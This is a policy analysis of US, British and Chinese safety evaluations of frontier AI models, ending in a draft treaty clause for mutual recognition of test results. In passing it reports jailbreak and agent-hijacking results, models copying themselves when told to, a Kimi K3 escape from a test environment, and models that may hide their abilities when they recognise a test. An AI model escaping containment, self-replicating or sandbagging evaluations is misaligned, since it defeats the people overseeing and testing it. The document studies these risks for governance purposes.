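President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. That September, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely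 as the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to hijack them, and the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Two months later, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

The 2026 reports are more technical. In April CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyberattacks, software, science, reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using a method from school examinations, in which the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the gap between the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ: p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). Fitting this formula to all the results puts every model on one scale. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and the best American model tested, GPT-5.5, scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving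 a given task were more than ten times V4's. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, an American model eight months older.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model matched an American model from December 2025 in overall capability and one from February 2026 in cyberattack capability. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused when the testers had it work as an agent over many steps to build working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

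Two weeks later the British and American institutes published a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so it can take over a small, badly defended network if somebody gives it a way in. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

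In the other main test, ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent on the same benchmark, with a margin of error of 0.9. UK AISI and CAISI do not explain the difference. It does not change the ranking, but a treaty threshold of 23 per cent would have fallen between GLM-5.2's two scores.

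The newest Chinese model in NIST's list of news items is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August. In more recent items, NIST calls the centre CAISSI, in line with the administration's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence".

### How people in China responded

Chinese commentators have tended to see US assessments of Chinese AI models as a campaign against Chinese industry. In September 2026 the editors of the Chinese journal *Wenhua Zongheng* (2026) introduced a translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The think tank wanted the US Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release. The editors, who were not speaking for the Chinese government, wrote that the various "security threats" in the report ultimately served to lobby the American state to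 suppress China.

Moonshot's behaviour suggests a more practical response. In July the two institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. In October the company announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and described how it had measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Chinese state media presented this as a product feature, including China Daily in *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). Nothing shows that the foreign test caused the change, and Moonshot had its own reasons to avoid supplying hackers. But a Chinese developer was measuring the same danger as the American and British testers, and thought it serious enough to give up some capability.

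### Chinese tests of American models

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published one of the best-known Chinese tests of an American model in December 2024. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B control of a computer and told each to make a working copy of itself. Llama succeeded in half of its trials and Qwen in 90 per cent. The researchers' conclusion that AI had crossed a red line was too strong, because the models were following instructions on a machine with few obstacles. The test did show that two openly available models, one from each country, had a similar and worrying ability to copy themselves.

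Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tested Chinese and American models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for its July 2025 risk report. It tested them in seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-copying, and collusion between AI systems. It then sorted the models into a green zone for routine use, a yellow zone that calls for stronger protections, and a red zone in which development or release should stop.

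No model reached the red zone. All were in the green zone for cyberattack and AI research, and most were in the yellow zone for manipulation. For biological and chemical weapons, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. An update in February 2026 focused on five of the seven areas and left out these weapons.

The laboratory develops models itself, so it was partly assessing its competitors. Its results still do not read as an attack on American products, because it applied the same zones to every model and placed models from both countries in the yellow zone. Limited access is a bigger problem, because outsiders can test closed American models only in the customer version, with its safeguards on. For its capability comparisons, CAISI tested the American models with the outer layer of safeguards off. A Chinese finding that an American model poses little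 cyber risk could therefore mean either that the model is weak or that its filters worked.

### What each country tests for

Neither set of research reports is a legal requirement. China's compulsory tests apply to AI services offered to its public and focus on model output. A 2024 standard from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists 31 risks in five groups, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and breaches of other people's rights. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The standard also lists deception, self-copying, malware, and biological and chemical weapons as long-term concerns, but sets no tests for them. A national standard based on the TC260 document took effect in November 2025.

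| Subject | CAISI's reports on Chinese models | China's 2024 standard for public services | Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Tested in detail | Long-term concern | Tested |
| Biological weapons | Tests of refusals | Long-term concern | Tested |
| Self-copying and deception | Not tested | Long-term concern | Tested |
| Political content | Tested in 2025 | Tested | Not tested |
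| Discrimination and privacy | Not tested | Tested | Not tested |

CAISI's list is far closer to the Shanghai laboratory's than either is to China's official standard. If China's internet regulator recognised CAISI's reports, it would learn almost nothing about whether a model met Chinese law, and CAISI would learn just as little about the items on its own list from tests done to the Chinese standard.

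Political content is the one subject on which both governments want tests but could not accept each other's. A model fails the Chinese standard if it undermines the Communist Party's account of sensitive events, while CAISI's 2025 test treated repeating that account as a failure. The United States also has political requirements under a July 2025 executive order, which tells federal agencies to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A recognition agreement would therefore have to exclude political content.

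The United States and China are closer in their general statements about AI risk than in their tests. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents in the original languages. It found at least moderate agreement on every major type of risk except privacy, and strong agreement on reliability and on telling users how a system works. But the documents were collected in April 2024, and President Trump has since revoked one of the main American ones, President Biden's executive order on AI. Agreeing that a risk matters is also far short of agreeing on how to measure it.

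### The talks of 2026

When Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. Relations then worsened. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, a practice called distillation. China called the accusation "groundless" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

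Twelve days later the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the two countries now had an AI dialogue and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the system would work. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI. But officials had already held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 and planned more, so the New York meeting was at most the first of a new series.

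China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that after Xi's visit to Washington that week, the Chinese foreign ministry announced an agreement to set up the dialogue, "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Axios reported in September that the American side had also announced both. Their scope is less certain than their existence, because Bessent had spoken of incidents that threaten national security, while the Chinese wording covers AI incidents in general.

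Two statements from the same week show why one side's account is unreliable on its own. On 24 September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Hours later Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, officials were working on AI cooperation as a possible outcome, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Afterwards, Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026). The Chinese account said that AI should always stay under human control. Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved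 in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

None of these reported commitments mentions shared tests or recognition of results. Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in Caixin, points out that the dialogue is for exchanging views and that an incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong. Abiri thinks the countries should next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. The second round of the dialogue was due in November.

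### Mutual recognition in Chinese texts

Chinese law already uses the term 互认 (*hùrèn*), or mutual recognition. The country's certification rules encourage international 互认 on equal terms, provided it does not harm national security or the public interest. The 2021 personal information law requires the state to promote 互认 of privacy rules and standards with other countries. The Cybersecurity Law uses the term domestically and calls for regulators to recognise each other's security tests so that companies need not repeat them. None of these provisions is about evaluations of frontier models, but Beijing would need no new legal concept to recognise foreign AI tests conditionally.

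*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, an expert paper from the World Internet Conference, makes the nearest proposal. It recommends that countries begin with exchanges on methods and joint evaluations and then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". It also recommends that evaluators report a model's harmful abilities separately from the risk that remains with safeguards on, which would remove one of the main obstacles to comparing American and Chinese reports. Contributors came from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, so the idea is at least familiar to some of the people who would have to carry it out.

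### Which methods could rivals share?

The main danger in cooperating on tests is that a rival learns something it can use. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that joint work might make AI more capable in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets from other fields such as weapons research, or give the rival a chance to plant a hidden flaw in shared software. They conclude that research on shared protocols and on ways to verify what the other side is doing with AI carries less risk.

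A protocol can specify how to run and report a test without revealing the tasks. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when their scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. This let both sides check a measuring method without revealing weapon designs. In the early 1960s, the United States also gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. These early locks were simple enough to explain without disclosing anything sensitive about the weapons.

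Containment, meaning ways to keep a model inside its test environment, may be the best AI candidate for cooperation, because it helps a rival test more safely and does little to make its models stronger. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in China Daily, suggests technical exchanges on containment, loss of control, and models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Both countries have had a recent incident. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and in August Kimi K3 got out of a test environment and onto the open internet, according to a letter by the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (Khanna (2026)).

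The objection about leaks is much harder to meet for elicitation. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. That short prompt brought out ability the testers would otherwise have missed. A similar prompt for designing a pathogen would show people how to misuse a model, and neither government should share it. The two governments can still agree on how to score tests, how to report uncertainty and when a test counts as valid. NIST already publishes much of this, including a draft guide to measuring how far AI helps people do things they otherwise could not, which is open for comment until February 2027. But the weapons tests would stay secret, even though a rival would most want to trust their results.

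### Tests that developers can prepare for

A developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. DeepSeek V4 gives a rough idea of the effect. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 looked about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI's results were largely similar on public tests of science and mathematics, where V4 scored within a few points of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or ahead of it. V4 fell further behind on tasks DeepSeek could not have seen, scoring 44 per cent on a private software test against 60 for Opus 4.6, and 46 against 63 on a restricted set of reasoning puzzles. These results do not prove that DeepSeek cheated, since public questions can get into training data by accident and companies everywhere report tests on which their models do well.

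The usual remedy is for each side to share its protocol but keep its tasks private. This protects the test, but the other government has to trust a score it cannot check. Committing to the test's contents in advance partly solves this problem. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw V4's results, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly. Rival institutes could go further by publishing a digital fingerprint of their tasks before the test and releasing the tasks after retiring them. The other side could then confirm that the tasks had not changed and run them on its own model. This would work for software tasks but not for weapons tasks, which would still be dangerous to publish after retirement.

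### Reports that a government can hold back

A government can also mislead a rival by leaving things out. Khanna's letter of August 2026 cites press reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing model assessments and had stopped publishing on Chinese propaganda and censorship. The centre had also lost one head after four days and another after three months. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration, but part of the complaint is easy to confirm. The reports on DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 have no section on political narratives, although the first DeepSeek report had one and the Action Plan calls for one. Chinese institutes are no freer to publish against their government's wishes.

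That omission was visible because readers could compare the report with an earlier one. A fixed list of contents would also let rival states spot omissions in each other's reports, because an institute that skipped the biology section would have to leave it blank.

The best check against false results is to repeat the test. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so a Chinese laboratory could do the same and dispute the findings. Foreign testers who have the weights can also check Moonshot's statement that it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits, and test whether further training restores that ability. The United States therefore has little need to recognise Chinese evaluations of models with published weights. China has more to gain from recognising American evaluations, because it cannot download closed American models.

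The distillation accusations create another problem for Chinese testers. Sending a closed model many thousands of test questions and saving the answers may look to its developer much like copying it. American companies would need a way to tell testing from copying, such as registered accounts with query limits, before any Chinese institute could test their models without suspicion.

### Results as trade weapons

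When CAISI published its first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The report compared prices and market adoption as well as security. A House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report in November likened Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which American networks had to remove at a cost of billions of dollars. It also warned that ordinary evaluations may fail to detect how Chinese models differ. That warning may be correct, but it makes a good result nearly useless to a Chinese company, because a sceptic can always say the test missed something.

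CAISI has published results that help Chinese companies, which is the best evidence that it isn't only trying to damage Chinese exports. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it reported that V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and said the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

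Even if testers are honest, a minister could use their work in a trade dispute. Governments could make this harder by keeping prices, market shares and national rankings out of any report they exchange, and by testing models from both countries under the same conditions. China Daily quotes the Brookings fellow Kyle Chan as favouring a start with "selective sharing". This could begin with incidents that are already public, since neither side could gain much commercial advantage from them and each would see how the other handles an unwelcome finding.

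## A recognition clause for AI evaluations, tested against the cases

Courts and regulators have set very different terms for recognition, and anyone drafting a clause for AI evaluations has to choose among them.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Equivalence test | Threshold for rebuttal | Access to evidence | Consequence of failure | Common court? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solange II | German constitutional court | Rights protection "essentially equivalent" in general | General decline, shown in detail at the outset | Published judgments | German review resumes | Disputed: the EU court claims the last word |
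| Bosphorus | European Court of Human Rights | "Equivalent", meaning comparable | Manifest deficiency in one case | Court files | The state answers for the breach | Yes, over the states but not the EU |
| Kadi | EU Court of Justice | None: full review | None needed | A summary | EU listing falls | No |
| Arrest warrants | Court receiving the warrant | Presumed respect for rights | General risk, then a specific one | Public reports, questions to the other court | Delay, then refusal | Yes |
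| Asylum transfers | Sending state | Presumed respect for rights | Real risk of inhuman treatment | Public reports | Transfer stops | Yes |
| Data sent to the US | European Commission, then the EU court | "Essentially equivalent" | Any shortfall, under strict review | Laws and assurances | Whole approval ends | No |
| Common Criteria | Each member | Competent certifier, common standard | None needed for national security | Trial certifications, periodic reassessment | Member declines the certificate | No |
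| US–China aircraft | Importing authority | Systems "sufficiently equivalent or compatible" | The authority's own judgment | Design files, sample audits | Own review or grounding | No |
| US audit inspections in China | American audit board | None: complete access | Obstruction | Full work papers, interviews | Trading ban after two years | No |
| California's clause | State emergency office | Federal rule "substantially equivalent" or stricter | Any fall below that | Text of the federal rule | State duty returns | Yes |

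The wording of the equivalence test matters little, since the same phrase, "essentially equivalent", set a standard that was almost impossible to fail in Germany but very hard for American privacy protection to meet.

Access to evidence matters far more. Five of the arrangements had no common court. In two, Kadi and the data transfers, the European side relied on summaries and assurances about secret work, and the EU's judges struck down its decisions. The other three have lasted, and in each the relying side could watch the work or inspect the files. Five cases prove little, and in aviation and auditing the relying side could also close its market. But rivals exchanging AI evaluations would probably start with summaries and assurances like those that failed in the two European cases.

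The type of harm also matters. European judges stop a surrender in advance when the person risks inhuman treatment in prison, but they let a business lose its aircraft and heard its complaint afterwards. A dangerous model could do harm that no later judgment can repair, so the prison cases are the better guide.

Finally, there are few frontier models. Germany's constitutional court can insist on proof of a general decline because a challenger has decades of judgments to compare. Two AI institutes might exchange only a dozen reports a year, so the models could be out of use before a pattern of failures emerges.

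### What others have proposed

The political scientist Kalypso Nicolaidis has argued since the 1990s for "managed" mutual recognition. *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer 2005) explains that an importing state gives up its own rules only on agreed terms, after an often political argument about which differences it can accept.

Nicolaidis and Shaffer distinguish between recognising another state's standards and recognising its tests. In the traditional kind of agreement, each side keeps its own standards, and laboratories in the exporting country test products against the importing country's rules. Testers therefore have to learn two sets of rules, and companies still pay for two tests. In 2004 the European Commission reviewed its experience, particularly with a 1997 agreement with the United States. It concluded that this kind of agreement had proved unattainable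 and preferred agreements based on equivalent or common standards. For AI, this suggests agreeing on a shared test before asking an American laboratory to certify compliance with European law, or a Chinese one with American law.

Nicolaidis gives another warning in a chapter of *EU Law Stories* (edited by Nicola and Davies, 2017). In 1979 the Court of Justice told Germany to admit a French blackcurrant liqueur, Cassis de Dijon, that was weaker than German law allowed. Politicians treated the ruling as a general principle of mutual recognition, although the court had left room for many exceptions. In 1986 the court let France keep out German woodworking machines, whose safety depended on German workers' better training. An AI model may likewise be safe with one country's users and dangerous with another's.

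Nicolaidis also compares these agreements to insecure contracts, because each side can only promise to keep supervising its own industry properly. She recommends that states write down when they may withdraw, consider a trial period, and make sure they can take back control. She thinks taking back control would be hardest where a service arrives by satellite or over a network, and most people use AI models over a network.

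*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) would give the decision to a new International AI Organization. It would certify countries rather than companies or models, by checking whether each had put minimum safety standards into law and could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse imports containing AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. In a stricter version, a country would have to adopt these trade bans to be certified itself. Unlike under most agreements, a state that broke this one would be punished unless other governments acted to spare it.

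The model is civil aviation, where a UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), audits how well each country supervises safety. Chinese aviation law already contains an equivalence clause, under which foreign airworthiness certificates and crew licences are valid if the requirements behind them match or exceed ICAO's minimum standards.

Rivals might find it easier to admit auditors who examine regulators than testers who examine models. However, a country with good laws and a capable regulator can still badly misjudge one product, as the United States did with the 737 MAX. The proposal also assumes that the leading AI states will regulate frontier models at home, but the United States still had no federal law for this in early December 2026. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over atomic power or aviation.

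Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, consider a friendlier pair, the EU AI Office and Britain's AISI. They sort the two bodies' tasks into those to do jointly, those to coordinate, those that need only an exchange of information, and those to keep separate. Their table lists "mutually recognise evaluation results" as an example of joint work, but they do not explain how it would operate. They recommend joint work mainly where little is sensitive, and would keep separate the tests that need secret information or deep access to a model. Recognition on those terms would leave out many of the results that a foreign government most needs.

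*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests dividing the work according to which states are involved. Like-minded states would set safety thresholds together, while a group that includes both the United States and China would work on procedures such as incident response plans.

### What a foreign pass is worth

A simple calculation shows how much a recognising state gains from another state's test. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and the test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and passes 95 per cent of safe ones. Nobody has measured these rates for frontier evaluations, so the figures are illustrative.

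Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test passes 20 of the dangerous ones and 855 of the safe ones. A model that has passed is therefore dangerous with a probability of 20/875, or about 2.3 per cent. In general, if p is the share of dangerous models, m the chance that a dangerous model passes and s the chance that a safe one does:

remaining risk = p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)·s)

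A second, independent test passes 4 of the 20 dangerous models and about 812 of the 855 safe ones, so about 0.5 per cent of the models that pass it are dangerous.

Suppose the foreign body passes 10 per cent of models regardless of their results. A dangerous model then passes with probability 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28, and a safe one with probability 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.955. At 50 per cent, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.975.

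| What the recognising state has | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One honest pass | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Two honest, independent passes | 4 | 812 | 0.5% |
| One pass from a body that ignores its results 10% of the time | 28 | 860 | 3.2% |
| One pass from a body that ignores them 50% of the time | 60 | 878 | 6.4% |

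Even the last body provides some information. If the recognising state adds an honest, independent test of its own, the risk falls to about 1.4 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent for its own test alone. But the calculation assumes that the body ignores its results at random. If it always passes the national champion, a pass for that company's model provides no information and leaves the risk at 10 per cent.

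The 0.5 per cent figure depends on the two tests missing different things. Suppose that 10 of the 100 dangerous models can recognise a test and hide their abilities from both institutes. Each institute still catches 80 of the 100, so it misses those 10 and another 10. The second test catches about nine of the other 10, which leaves about 11 dangerous models and a risk of 1.3 per cent. If both institutes miss the same 20, the second test removes only safe models and the risk rises slightly, to 2.4 per cent. Shared blind spots are probably one reason the flaw in Infineon's security chips went unnoticed for so long.

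The 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects developers to resist repeated evaluations that produce the same evidence. Its argument implies that their objection is reasonable if the institutes have the same blind spots. A recognising state should therefore spend its own testing time on different methods.

Retesting is a poor way to catch dishonesty if the state compares only passes and fails. If the foreign body is honest, a retest will reject about 6.7 per cent of the models the body passed, most of them safe models that fail by mistake. If the body ignores half its results, the figure is 9.8 per cent. Telling these rates apart reliably would take several hundred retests, far more than two institutes could do, so they would have to compare the results task by task.

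### A draft clause

The clause below is for two rival states. Its time limits are rough judgments, and negotiators might well choose others.

> **1. Scope.** Each state shall accept the other's findings on cyberattacks for models that the developer hosts. For biological and chemical weapons, and for models whose weights the developer will publish, each state shall act on the other's warnings about models from the other's own territory but need not accept favourable findings. The clause does not cover political content or military models. It lapses after one year unless both states renew it.

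The clause begins with one danger, an approach taken from the European agreement on smart cards. That danger is cyberattack, because American, British and Chinese researchers already test for it and can use software flaws that are already public. The clause excludes military models, following the national security exception in the Common Criteria. The European Commission has been reluctant to withdraw its approvals of American privacy protection, so recognition under this clause lapses each year unless a government acts to renew it.

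As Bucknall and colleagues' preference for shared protocols suggests, the two states should agree on the cyber protocol before the clause takes effect.

> **2. Version and expiry.** A finding covers one version of a model, with the tools, safeguards and intended users that the report describes. It expires after six months, or as soon as any of these changes in a way that could raise the risk.

Common Criteria certificates also cover one version in one configuration, but they can last five years. The clause's reference to users comes from the woodworking machines case. A developer can make small changes without a new test, much as the American and Chinese aviation authorities accept each other's approval of minor design changes.

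> **3. Presumption.** The recognising state shall treat a finding as sound if the report follows the agreed protocol, has every section completed, gives the result of each attempt and names who ran each test. The recognised state shall report any change in its institute's leadership, funding or mandate within 14 days.

The clause requires results rather than a summary because of Kadi. It requires the testers to be named because Boeing's own employees helped to certify the 737 MAX. The duty to report changes comes from the US–China aviation procedures.

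The clause does not require formal accreditation. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* scores countries partly on whether their national accreditation body has joined a worldwide recognition arrangement for laboratories and certifiers. Accreditation can help show that a laboratory is competent and keeps proper records, but it is much weaker evidence that the staff can draw out a frontier model's hidden abilities.

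> **4. Access and spot checks.** The recognising state may choose up to three models a year and repeat any test on them, or run its own tests, without giving reasons. The recognised state may test first for up to 21 days. It shall then ensure that neither the developer nor its own agencies prevent the check. If either does, the presumption ends for that model. A bad result does not by itself end recognition.

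The free choice of models and the rule on bad results come from the American audit inspections in China. The limit of three protects developers from harassment. Trager and colleagues note that the International Electrotechnical Commission's certification system is stricter, barring member countries from duplicating each other's tests to keep the process from becoming onerous or political. Rivals could hardly accept that rule for AI, because repeating tests is one of their few ways to check each other's honesty.

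> **5. Rebuttal.** A finding loses the presumption when specific, credible evidence casts serious doubt on it. The recognised state has 14 days to answer questions, and the other state may treat silence as evidence. Two rebuttals in a year suspend recognition for that danger.

The threshold comes from Moldovan's case, because proving the general decline that Solange II requires could take years. The rule on silence comes from the later judgments on Polish arrest warrants.

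> **6. Emergency suspension.** A state may suspend recognition at once if it reasonably suspects a risk of serious harm. It shall give its evidence within 14 days. The suspension lapses after 90 days unless a new test supports the suspicion or the other state has refused access.

This follows China's decision to ground the 737 MAX before it had proof of a fault. The time limits are there because a government could also suspend recognition to gain an advantage in a trade dispute.

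> **7. Review.** A reviewer from a third country may see secret material from both states and recommend whether a suspension should continue. The recommendation takes effect after 30 days unless the recognising state's head of government rejects it in writing, with reasons.

This adapts the default rule behind the UN Ombudsperson's recommendations. The recognising state keeps the power to make the final decision, as an importing aviation authority does, but its leader has to take responsibility for using that power.

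> **8. Return.** After a suspension for a faulty finding, the recognised state shall explain the fault, re-examine every finding that relied on the same method and repeat the failed test with the recognising state. The recognising state shall then decide within 60 days whether to lift the suspension.

The search for other affected findings comes from the EU's cybersecurity certification scheme. The deadline is a response to China's long delay in clearing the 737 MAX.

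### An ally loses access to a model

Suppose Britain and the United States had already agreed to this clause when the White House reportedly made its request in September 2026. Washington could have tested each new model first, but would have had to give British testers access after 21 days. If it had not, Britain would have stopped presuming that American findings on that model were sound, but would have kept relying on American findings about other models.

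The duty has to fall on the government because a company may be legally unable to fulfil it. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that, earlier in 2026, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Under a ban like that, British testers would need a legal exemption even if the company wanted to help them.

In October The Straits Times reported that Washington had reversed its request. Under the clause, Britain could then have tested the models and resumed relying on American findings about them without new negotiations.

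But the clause would not have got Britain access to the model in September. Britain's institute cannot block a release, so losing British recognition would have done Washington and the developers very little harm. The clause protects Britain from relying on a result it cannot check. To get access, Britain would also need something to withhold, such as permission to sell the model to British hospitals and banks.

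### A rival's institute comes under pressure

Suppose a government replaces the head of its AI institute, and the staff understand that they should not embarrass a national company. Nobody puts this in writing. Under both Solange II and the rulings on Polish arrest warrants, the recognising state would have to wait for proof that might never appear.

Under the draft clause, the government has to report the change of leadership, but the change does not suspend recognition, because institutes also change their leaders and priorities for ordinary reasons. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts in the mandate of Britain's institute within 15 months, from broad AI safety to narrower national security concerns. A partner relying on the institute's work would need to know about these shifts, even though they are not a sign of dishonesty.

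The recognising state would respond by using its spot checks on the favoured company's models. It would rerun the agreed tasks and compare its results with the institute's, attempt by attempt, which would probably reveal any invented results. A blank section would show if the institute had dropped a subject.

Weak effort is harder to detect, because testers who would rather not find a dangerous ability can follow the protocol exactly without trying the prompts or tools that would bring it out. Part 4 therefore lets the recognising state add its own tests. The clause works fairly well against crude pressure, but with only three checks a year, a careful government could still protect one model.

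### A recognised model causes serious harm

A state accepts a foreign finding that a hosted model gives little help with cyberattacks. Two months later, criminals use the model to shut down several hospitals. The state suspends recognition that day and, if its domestic law allows it, makes the company stop offering the service.

The accepting state should be slower to accuse the other side of lying. On the figures used above, a state that accepts 20 models after honest tests has a 37 per cent chance of accepting at least one dangerous model. The chance rises to 73 per cent if the foreign body ignores half its results. The attack therefore roughly doubles the odds that the body is dishonest, but it is not strong evidence on its own.

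The investigators would first compare the model the criminals used with the version in the report. If the developer had added a tool after the test, the finding might have been correct but no longer in force. If the version was the same, the two states would repeat the test together. The recognised state would then have to search its other reports for the same fault, and the company's competitors might face new tests too.

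The company may challenge the ban in court, and after Kadi II a European government would need the full results to defend it. The recognising government would also have to answer to its own public and, like Belgium after it trusted Greece, could not easily blame the other side. The clause provides no compensation for the victims, who would depend on domestic law and on the company having assets within reach.

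### Can it work without a common court?

Rivals have nothing like the EU's Court of Justice to settle which test applies. EU institutions have long tied mutual recognition to mutual trust, and Wischmeyer asks in *Generating Trust Through Law?* whether law can restore or advance that trust. It would be unwise to count on such trust between the United States and China.

The aircraft and audit arrangements show that two states can cooperate without a court if each can check what matters and stop when it is dissatisfied. The outside reviewer and the time limits in the draft clause make abuse more embarrassing, but they cannot prevent it. A government that wants to suspend recognition for political reasons can invent a suspicion, reject the reviewer's advice and accept the bad publicity. The lack of a court is a good reason to keep the presumption weak and the scope narrow, but not to refuse recognition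 altogether, because each state would then have to run every test itself or go without the results.

### There is no settled measure of protection

German judges could compare European case law with a written list of rights and decades of rulings interpreting them. Nobody has an equivalent list for frontier AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that evaluators lack standard methods for attacking models and scoring them, which makes their evidence hard to verify or reproduce. It also notes that jurisdictions emphasise different things, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities or human oversight. Even allied institutes disagreed over a school mathematics benchmark until they compared their code.

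This is a decisive objection to any clause under which one state accepts another's verdict that a model is "safe". The draft clause avoids such verdicts by covering only findings that record how a model performed on agreed tasks. Each state decides for itself how much hacking ability to allow. This saves less work than full recognition, because the recognising state still has to judge the risk. Relying on test results also makes the common protocol essential, and the two states may need a year or more of joint tests to write one.

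### Models change faster than reviews

Adequacy decisions and Common Criteria issuers can go four or five years between full reviews, and several generations of frontier models can appear in that time. AI institutes have not shown that they can keep pace either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no published joint exercise by the international network after the one in July 2025.

Making findings expire after six months stops the two states from relying on old results, but not on old methods. As models improve, a larger share of them may be dangerous. If the share rose from 10 to 30 per cent, the chance that a model was dangerous despite an honest pass on the same test would be 8.3 per cent instead of 2.3. That is a higher risk than remains today after a pass from the institute that ignores half its results. The two states would therefore have to improve the protocol whenever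 they renewed the clause, or let the clause lapse.

Speed is also an argument for recognition. If developers release new versions every few weeks, a government that tests each one itself will fall behind sooner than one that shares the work.

### Some harm cannot be undone

In most of the recognition cases, mistakes could be corrected, though the correction came too late for the people on the two 737 MAX flights that crashed. If a model has helped somebody start an epidemic, or its weights are already public, withdrawing recognition achieves almost nothing.

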